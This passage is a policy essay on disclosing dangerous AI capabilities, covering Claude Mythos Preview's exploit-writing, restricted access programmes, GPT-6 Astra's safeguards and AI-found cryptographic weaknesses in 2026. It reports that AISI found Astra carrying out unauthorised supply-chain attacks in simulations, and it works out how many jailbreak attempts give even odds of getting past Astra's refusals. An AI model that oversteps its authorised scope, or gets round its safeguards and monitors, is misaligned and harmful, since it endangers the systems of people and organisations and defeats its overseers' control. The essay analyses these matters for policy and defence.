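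OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, but they seemed to lack the necessary skill, and there was no evidence that anyone had gone further. Governments and well-organised criminals were much harder to observe. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If so, some people got the idea from the warning itself, which is the risk Bostrom saw in drawing attention to a danger.

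Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. The announcement got a lot of press attention, and OpenAI saw little sign that year of the harm it had feared. But it then published evidence that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than it had thought. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have had little reason to publish that.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 didn't stop others from building similar models. Two master's students at Brown University published one, partly to show how easy it was. A student in Munich also reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. OpenAI accepted that, once it had described the model and released the smaller versions, motivated people could reproduce the rest. A leak can make a staged release fail much faster. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its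 image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Attackers and defenders

OpenAI called its policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. Its critics also borrowed from that field. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous. He later argued that they were, and defended publishing his own team's model in full because researchers needed such models to build defences.

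*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) questions whether arguments about software flaws apply to AI. Among attackers, publication mostly helps those who couldn't have made a discovery themselves but are skilled enough to use it. Suppose that, of 100 people who want to do harm, 10 could work out a technique alone, another 20 could use it after reading a paper, and 70 could do neither. Publishing the paper adds 20 capable attackers, while publishing a tool that anyone can run adds 90.

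Defenders benefit from disclosure only if a good defence exists, they wouldn't have found it anyway, and they can get it to the people who need it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions fairly well. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. In other fields the defence may be expensive or may not exist. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Fake text is probably closer to this case, because no update can stop readers from believing it. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software.

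They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They advised researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do, since every group could use this excuse. Whether attackers could make the discovery on their own still matters, because researchers can't prevent that by agreeing to keep quiet.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

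On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Programmers can fix each flaw that such a model finds, as Shevlane and Dafoe's account of software assumes, but these fixes don't remove the model's ability to find more.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. They first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then ran many copies of the model on different files, starting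 with the most promising. Another copy then checked each report and discarded trivial ones.

One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

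Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. In one experiment, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into free software and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

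Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a computer overnight and had a working exploit by morning. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, releasing the model could have helped many people who would have gained nothing from a research paper. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the model's ability to build complete attacks was one of the main reasons for its limited release.

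The model's ability to write exploits came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from specific training by Anthropic. The same improvements made it better at repairing flaws. Rivals building better programming assistants were therefore likely to end up with a similar model, whether or not they were interested in hacking.

### Who got access

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and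 reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, adding industries it had mostly missed at first, such as power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic looked for organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

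This rule is reasonable, because a repair to Windows protects people who have never heard of Glasswing. But it favours companies that are already large, and Anthropic applied it itself. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, so early access could help them win customers from competitors who had to wait. Palo Alto Networks reported that models like Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. A smaller competitor might reasonably object to an AI company deciding which security firms can work that fast.

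The number of users also doesn't show where access would do the most good. Results varied even between programs that were already heavily checked. In curl, a program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. If that were typical, access would help neglected projects more than well-protected ones. But Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while trying out the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic would probably have had to let organisations try the model before it could tell who needed it most.

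*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind. But setting one up would have taken time, and Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. That may excuse Anthropic for choosing the first partners itself, but it is a weaker excuse for each later expansion.

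### Thousands of unfixed flaws

When Anthropic announced the model, over 99 per cent of the software flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so the company couldn't describe them safely. Anthropic used coordinated disclosure, but maintainers were already receiving many worthless reports written with AI, so six outside security firms first reproduced the model's findings, judged their severity and wrote reports on the real ones. Some maintainers preferred to get the findings directly, without this check.

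According to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were as serious, or nearly as serious, as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

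Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many are volunteers, and Project Glasswing gave them urgent work they had not asked for. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws that were still unfixed. On 2 November, the public count from Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Maintainers had fixed 629 of them, or about one in eight. This backlog weakens the case for early access, which helps defenders only if they can fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. It also strengthens the case for withholding the model, since attackers who had it could look for the same unfixed flaws.

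Outsiders could not examine a flaw until its disclosure period ended, so Anthropic published a hash of each finding. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from the hash, or write a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had already written those words when the hash appeared. Withdrawn findings stay on the list, so Anthropic can't quietly remove its mistakes.

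A hash doesn't show that a hidden flaw is serious, or that Anthropic found it first. The security company VulnCheck examined the list and found several flaws that someone had apparently fixed before Anthropic reported them. The startup AISLE, for example, had already found and fixed one in OpenSSL. These cases are more evidence of rediscovery, and they mean that some of the flaws on Anthropic's list were less secret than they appeared.

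### What outsiders confirmed

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could solve any exercises at that level. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to control fully. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take full control of the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

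The test network had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access. Anthropic's broader warning about the world's most important software depended more on flaws found in real programs.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. AISLE claimed that even small, publicly downloadable models could recognise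 several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype. They were also good advertising, because Anthropic could show that it had a model too powerful to sell to everyone and then sell it to some of the largest companies in the world. The $100 million in free usage was generous, but it probably cost Anthropic less than that, since the figure appears to use the company's own prices. But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else. It also published a 244-page description of a model that most readers couldn't buy, which it had never done before, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A company can profit from a true warning, so outside tests are better evidence of whether the warning is true than the company's motives are.

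### How soon others caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Some people thought the two were equally good at hacking, which made Anthropic's caution look theatrical. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to the fact that there were two versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was close to an early one, but the partners had received a stronger one. The results on The Last Ones, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and later tests, show the difference:

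| Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 |

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated it jointly with AISI. By then, four models with private weights but publicly sold access had also completed the simulation, the best in seven of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not simply have repeated the attacks.

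Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, and users can remove its protections. Kimi K3's protections did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, but it was still far behind the best models at writing exploits. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome, it never gained full control, while the best models did so for 20 on average. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two slightly older downloadable models were about as capable as private models released four to seven months before them. Defenders with early access therefore had perhaps half a year before attackers could run something similar on their own computers, although Mythos Preview may take longer to match because it was a large advance.

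Announcing a capability shows rivals that it is achievable. Publishing Fermi's graphite figure might have had this effect in 1940, and news of Mythos Preview could have encouraged companies to spend more on cyber capabilities. A week after the announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security work, and opened its access programme to thousands of verified professionals, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026). But OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response within a few weeks. It was already close to the same capability, so it probably learned little from the announcement.

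Criminals may have learned more, because Carlini and colleagues described their search method and said that models already on sale could find serious flaws almost everywhere. They published this because defenders without Mythos Preview could use the same advice. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely secret, software companies would have had less reason to speed up their repairs and would have been unprepared when similar models appeared a few months later. The warning therefore seems justified, though Anthropic could have included less detail about the search method.

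### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released a more capable model to the public and restricted only some of its uses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety rules. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws on which Kimi K3 had done poorly. During a newer version of the test, it found and exploited two zero-days that nobody had planted.

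OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. It gave the model to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers within days, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and more defenders were to get access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, the model refuses dangerous requests, and separate monitoring systems can stop it mid-task.

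This lets ordinary customers use a better model for programming, research or office work, which Anthropic's first approach did not. But it depends on the protections working. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. If each trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The monitoring systems should lower these odds, and OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers risky. Someone who steals access from a trusted tester would face fewer obstacles.

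OpenAI acknowledged that the protections would also prevent some government agencies and businesses from repairing their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Attackers ignore the rules and can wait for a model without protections, so the restrictions may most affect defenders who can't easily prove who they are, such as a volunteer maintaining a small program. OpenAI says that it expects to loosen the restrictions as it learns which ones are unnecessary, and that it wants such models to help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

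Anthropic has moved towards the same approach. Its most capable models for hacking still go only to vetted organisations, but *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 with stricter protections, and has been on general sale since 1 September. In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's single list of partners with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply. An application process with published requirements is fairer than an invitation, provided applicants can find out why the company rejected them.

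Choosing users carefully does little to prevent harm that no user intended, because a model could carry out an unauthorised attack even when a trusted defender is running it. OpenAI reported that Astra was much better than its predecessor at staying within its instructions, and that it made no attempt to break into forbidden systems in a test designed to elicit such attempts. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

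## The cryptographic weaknesses AI labs found in 2026

The flaws that Mythos Preview found in browsers and operating systems were coding mistakes that programmers could correct. In 2026 AI models also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, which people can usually avoid only by switching to a different encryption method. Anthropic published two such results in July. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found others, but kept almost everything about them secret.

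### The attacks Anthropic published

One of the July results concerned HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Such a scheme lets someone sign a document with a private key so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most signature schemes now in use. HAWK was a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, which consists of encryption and signature methods that use different mathematics to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by NIST, the American standards institute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

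HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A forger must work out how two descriptions of the same grid fit together. Mythos Preview found a symmetry, a way of moving HAWK's grid that leaves it looking the same, and used it to skip much of the search. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but nobody had found one. Experts had expected an attack on a small version of HAWK to take about 2⁶⁴ steps. Mythos Preview's attack takes 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could recover the lost strength by doubling the size of its keys, but that would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

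The other result concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES. Mythos Preview studied the version of AES that scrambles data in ten rounds, and attacked a weakened form with only seven, as researchers often do to judge a cipher's safety margin. The best earlier attack stored partial calculations in a huge table, then looked up guesses in it. At one stage the attacker had to try 256 possible values. Mythos Preview invented a fingerprint that is the same whichever value is right, so the attacker can skip that guess. The fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with other savings the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

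The attack is still useless to a criminal, who would have to persuade the cipher's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the criminal's choosing. At a billion billion messages a second, that would take about 1.3 million years.

Anthropic had good reasons to think publication was safe. Nobody was using HAWK, and the competition existed to find such weaknesses before a scheme came into use. The AES attack did not work on the full cipher. Anthropic also told HAWK's designers in June, consulted academics, and gave advance copies to the American government and companies in the industry. The designers lost the most, because their scheme is now much less likely to become a standard.

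Publishing how the model found the attacks was riskier. At first the model did not seriously attempt the AES problem because it judged improvement impossible. A researcher who was not an expert in cryptography told it to try harder, and gave it only three more substantial instructions over the following days. Anthropic published these prompts, the cost, and a record of the model's reasoning at the moment of discovery. A rival could learn that a good model, some persistence and $100,000 might be enough to weaken a cipher that people use. Anthropic seems to have anticipated the problem, since it asked in the same article what researchers should do if a model found an attack with immediate effects.

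### From private talks to a public warning

By then the American government may already have been discussing that question with the companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report (VandeHei, 2026), dates the private conversations to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

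*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused such work at the NSA's request. One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. On 30 November The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to the passage quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

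Also on 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of the new post-quantum standards. It had first shown the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers, who judged it interesting but no threat to anything in use. The timing was unfortunate because many people assumed the next warning was about this research.

That warning came on 2 December, when the NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices added in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported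 the call that day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. VandeHei reports that the NSA gave its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the research.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part in the discoveries on 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name any algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They set no date for publishing the methods later.

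The accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, while Reuters' sources said all three had. The companies' joint statement didn't mention a pause. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the New York Times reported a request made "in recent weeks", which is hard to reconcile with a pause that began in October. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, dates the order to the week of the public warning but also repeats the October date. The companies may have slowed down in stages or received more than one request.

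### What each audience learned

| Audience | What it learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| American agencies | The companies' progress, and then the weaknesses themselves | From the summer; exact dates are secret |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | That the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use | By 3 December |
| Cloudflare | Something serious whose details it could not share | By 2 December |
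| The public | That some cryptography in use is weaker than people thought, and what to replace it with | 2 and 5 December |
| Investors | The same public statements, mixed with rumours | From 2 December |

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British centre got its information from an NSA briefing, so its confirmation was useful but not fully independent. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive. He wrote on 2 December that Cloudflare had learned of "a big deal" and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key cryptography. But the Financial Times reported that the AI companies had not broken RSA-2048, a very common version of RSA.

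NIST, which sets the civilian standards, could have cleared this up. It published a short statement late on 3 December but did not link to it from its home page. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST named no algorithm and seemed to be discussing Anthropic's published lattice work, not the secret findings. It did promise a faster timetable for retiring older methods. Hospital IT staff could learn from this that they should hurry, but not which systems to change first.

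Bitcoin's owners prove ownership with elliptic-curve signatures, so anyone who could forge these might steal their coins. Investors reacted badly, and by 3 December Bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low, according to Constantin's *Prince* (2026). Wheatley reports that Bitcoin fell by more than 20 per cent and Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, by 15 per cent. Wheatley attributes the falls to a disclosure on Friday, although the announcements came on a Wednesday and a Saturday. On the Thursday, someone moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets, untouched for almost 17 years, to newer, safer addresses.

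Some of the people who sold probably overreacted. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But the sellers could not judge the danger themselves, and for months a few officials and company staff had held information that could move the market.

### Guessing the missing name

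Within hours of the NSA's advisory, outsiders were trying to work out which algorithm the government meant. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, compared the agency's detailed guidance with its earlier advice. The agency wanted operators to remove several common methods but would accept larger versions of others as a stopgap. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the very common P-256, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

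Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier. If the NSA would have left the curve out anyway, leaving it out again reveals little. Flyorov's reasoning about the missing fission papers likewise worked only because the silence was so unusual. On 3 December, though, Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, and Google's Chrome team said that from March 2027 its browser would stop trusting P-256 keys held by the organisations that vouch for websites. Google was among the companies in the secret talks, so its timetable may be a better clue than the NSA's list. Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that the rumours had gone from vague to specific by 5 December.

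Even if the guess is right, "broken" can mean very different things. In elliptic-curve cryptography the private key is a number, and the owner multiplies a published point on a curve by that number to get the public key, which is another point. An attacker has to work backwards from the two points to the number, which for P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers may call the curve broken if someone finds any substantially faster way. They would be excited by an attack of 2¹⁰⁰ steps or one of 2⁸⁰. On computers that manage a billion billion steps a second, the first would take about 40,000 years and the second about two weeks, so only the second would endanger a bank.

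The agencies could have avoided most of this guessing with a cover story. Quantum computers were already a good public reason to change cryptographic methods, so the NSA could have demanded a faster move without mentioning AI, and people would have had less reason to search for a hidden weakness. But many would have ignored another warning about quantum computers, and those who later learned the truth would have trusted the agency even less. The agencies instead chose partial disclosure, which gave potential attackers a fairly good idea of where to look.

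### Time to change methods

Coordinated disclosure works poorly here because no single vendor can fix the problem. The replacement already exists, but every bank, hospital and phone maker has to install it. A June 2026 executive order gave American agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. American and British authorities want the change complete by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Publishing the method now could leave some people exposed for years.

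How much secrecy helps depends on what the cryptography protects. A forged signature is useful only while others still accept signatures of that type, so a forger gains nothing if the method stays secret until everybody has switched. But a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them later. The NSA said adversaries were already doing this.

Suppose a hospital needs four years to switch, and each record it sends must stay private for ten. A hostile state stores every record and learns the secret attack after six years. It can then read all four years of records while they should still be private. If a warning persuades the hospital to switch in one year, the state can read only that year's records, and the other three years' records are safe. Keeping the method secret would protect the first year's records too, but only if the secret lasted for at least a decade. Early warning therefore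 matters more than secrecy for messages, though secrecy does more for signatures.

This supports the decision to warn people in December and raises the question of why nobody warned them sooner. The companies say they consulted the government closely on timing and stressed the need to move quickly. Officials presumably needed time to check the findings and prepare advice. But everything sent with a weakened method during those months is permanently at risk, and the senders had no say in the delay.

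Upgrading in haste is also risky. Soghoian fears an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning, and points to the recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration. Clearer information might reduce the risk, since an organisation that knew that only its 256-bit curves were affected could leave other systems for later. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. They know what to replace and can afford to do it quickly. Small organisations that lack both the knowledge and the money will face more of the remaining danger.

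### Should the research stop?

The request to pause goes further than withholding a result, because it prevents people from learning what nobody yet knows. The best justification for it is the risk of theft. An attack on a curve might fit on a few pages, and a spy who copied them would not need the model that wrote them. Intelligence officials reportedly worried that the companies were responsible for their own security. If that security is poor, it makes sense to produce fewer things worth stealing until it improves. Bostrom made this point about countries that keep inventing weapons faster than they can protect them.

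Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role, calling encryption a special case because of the state's strong interest in it. In their joint statement, however, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written in Fortune that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

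The second argument is particularly strong now. The government is telling everyone to move to post-quantum standards, which have had far less scrutiny than RSA. A laptop could break one earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour. Valsorda found the November lattice paper reassuring because it suggested that the AI companies had attacked the new standards and found nothing worse. A general pause takes away that reassurance just when people need it. The Times' version of the request, which would let a small team continue in coordination with the NSA, would do less damage if the team were free to test the new standards and publish the results.

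Soghoian thinks the policy will fail anyway because foreign companies will carry on: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If nothing else separated the two countries, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. This probably exaggerates the loss, since Anthropic could keep improving its models while they did no work on cryptography. Still, the NSA needs a reason to think that American restraint will delay a Chinese discovery. Preventing theft will delay it only if Chinese researchers would not soon make the discovery themselves.

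The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to the Reuters report in Geo News. It may require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, limit what paying customers can do with AI models in this field, and ask to see significant findings first. Clearances are normal for government contractors but rare in theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreigners, and some cryptographers might lose access to their own results if those became secret. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

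A first look is reasonable if the NSA uses it to prepare defences. But the NSA also breaks codes, as it did in the days of DES, and could use a new attack while deciding when to warn everyone else. Wheatley quotes Soghoian as saying that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In December the NSA told the world to stop using methods that it might otherwise have exploited, which is some evidence that it put defence first. By then, though, it had less to lose by giving the warning, because two companies already knew of the weaknesses.

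One remedy would be to let several bodies, including NIST, see the findings first and at the same time, with a deadline for warning the public. Soghoian would also let cryptographers hear the details and speak about them, with NIST as the government's main spokesman. More people could then leak the attack, but they would include people whose job is to protect users and whom other experts might believe. The present arrangement does poorly by the standard of second-order publicity, since the public learned of the pause from leaks and the NSA has shown its proposed rules only to the companies they would bind.

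### Two discoveries, or three

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses within a few months of each other, apparently independently. The companies never said that they had found the same weakness. If they had, this would look like rediscovery at a rate far above the yearly rates that researchers measured for software flaws. Two different weaknesses would instead be evidence that the field contains many within reach of current models. Either possibility would make it harder for a government to keep a lead.

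The two discoveries may also be less independent than they seem. The companies train similar models on much the same published mathematics and hire from the same small group of researchers. If one heard a rumour that the other had succeeded, it would have known the search was worthwhile. Outsiders could judge this better with the exact dates, which the companies have withheld. A gap of a week would suggest that such a secret can hardly last, while a gap of five months would leave more hope of keeping one.

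Suppose, as an invented example, that ten groups have good enough models, and each has a 10 per cent chance a year of finding a given weakness. The chance that none has found it is about 35 per cent after one year and 12 per cent after two. The December warnings probably raised each group's chance, because they confirmed there was something to find. A secret that lasts one or two years could still protect signatures on systems that switch by 2027, but not on the many that will switch in 2030 or later.

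Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew how to attack 256-bit curves at great expense when it stopped approving P-256 in 2015, and that it spoke up only because AI models could now reproduce the attack. If so, the agency kept the attack secret as it had done with differential cryptanalysis, but on a much larger scale, since browsers and messaging apps around the world relied on such curves. The dates fit this theory, but they also fit ordinary caution about quantum computers and a preference for longer keys. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technical officer, said the discovery was new, but he may not have known everything the NSA knew. Only people with access to the agency's classified files can settle the matter.

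### Proving a claim without giving away the method

Outsiders could check Anthropic's results in July because it published its papers and the code for the HAWK attack, but in December they had to trust two companies and two governments. Cryptographic methods can reduce the trust required.

The simplest is a hash commitment, which Anthropic already used for the software flaws found by Mythos Preview. OpenAI, for example, could publish the hash of a full account of its discovery now and the account itself some years later. The account should include a long string of random digits. Without them, someone could hash a list of likely sentences, such as "P-256 takes 2⁸⁰ steps to break", and see whether one matched. But a commitment doesn't show that the account is true.

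A live test gives better evidence. An outsider creates a new key pair and gives the company the public key, and the company returns the private key. Outsiders learn which algorithm is weak but not how the attack works. The test is practical only for attacks that need little computation. If breaking a full-size key takes 40,000 years, the company could at best break a smaller one, and outsiders would have to guess how the attack scales.

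A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a small example, Alice wants to show that she knows a secret number *x* for which 2ˣ leaves the remainder 13 when divided by 23. Her number is 7, since 2⁷ is 128, which leaves the remainder 13. All the calculations below use remainders after division by 23.

1. Alice picks a random number, say 4, and sends Bob 2⁴, which is 16.
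2. Bob replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. Alice multiplies her secret by the challenge and adds her random number, which gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps here, so she can subtract 22 and send 3.
4. Bob checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both sides come to 8.

If Alice didn't know *x*, she could prepare a correct answer for only one of Bob's eleven possible challenges. She would have a 1 in 11 chance of fooling him once, and a 1 in 1,331 chance of fooling him three times in a row. Bob learns nothing about *x* because the random number disguises it in her answer. He could have invented the whole exchange alone by choosing the challenge and the answer first, then working out an opening message to match. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can find *x* by trying every possibility.

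The same idea extends to whole programs. A company could publish the hash of its attack program and use the hash to generate test keys, so that it couldn't choose easy ones. It would then prove that the hidden program recovered those keys within a stated number of steps. Google's quantum researchers did something similar in March 2026, after designing a more efficient quantum attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. They withheld the design but published a zero-knowledge proof to support their estimates.

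Such a proof would not suit every discovery. Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES, so the program cannot be tested. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack worked. A company could instead write the argument in a form that a computer can check, and prove in zero knowledge that the checker accepted it, though this might take a lot of work. The statement being proved must also include what the attack breaks and how fast, which is what the government and the companies wanted to hide in December.

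A plain hash commitment would not have had that drawback, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not include one in their joint statement. It could have covered the methods, the dates and what they told the government. It would have revealed nothing to attackers and would eventually have let the public check whether the warning came as promptly as the companies said.

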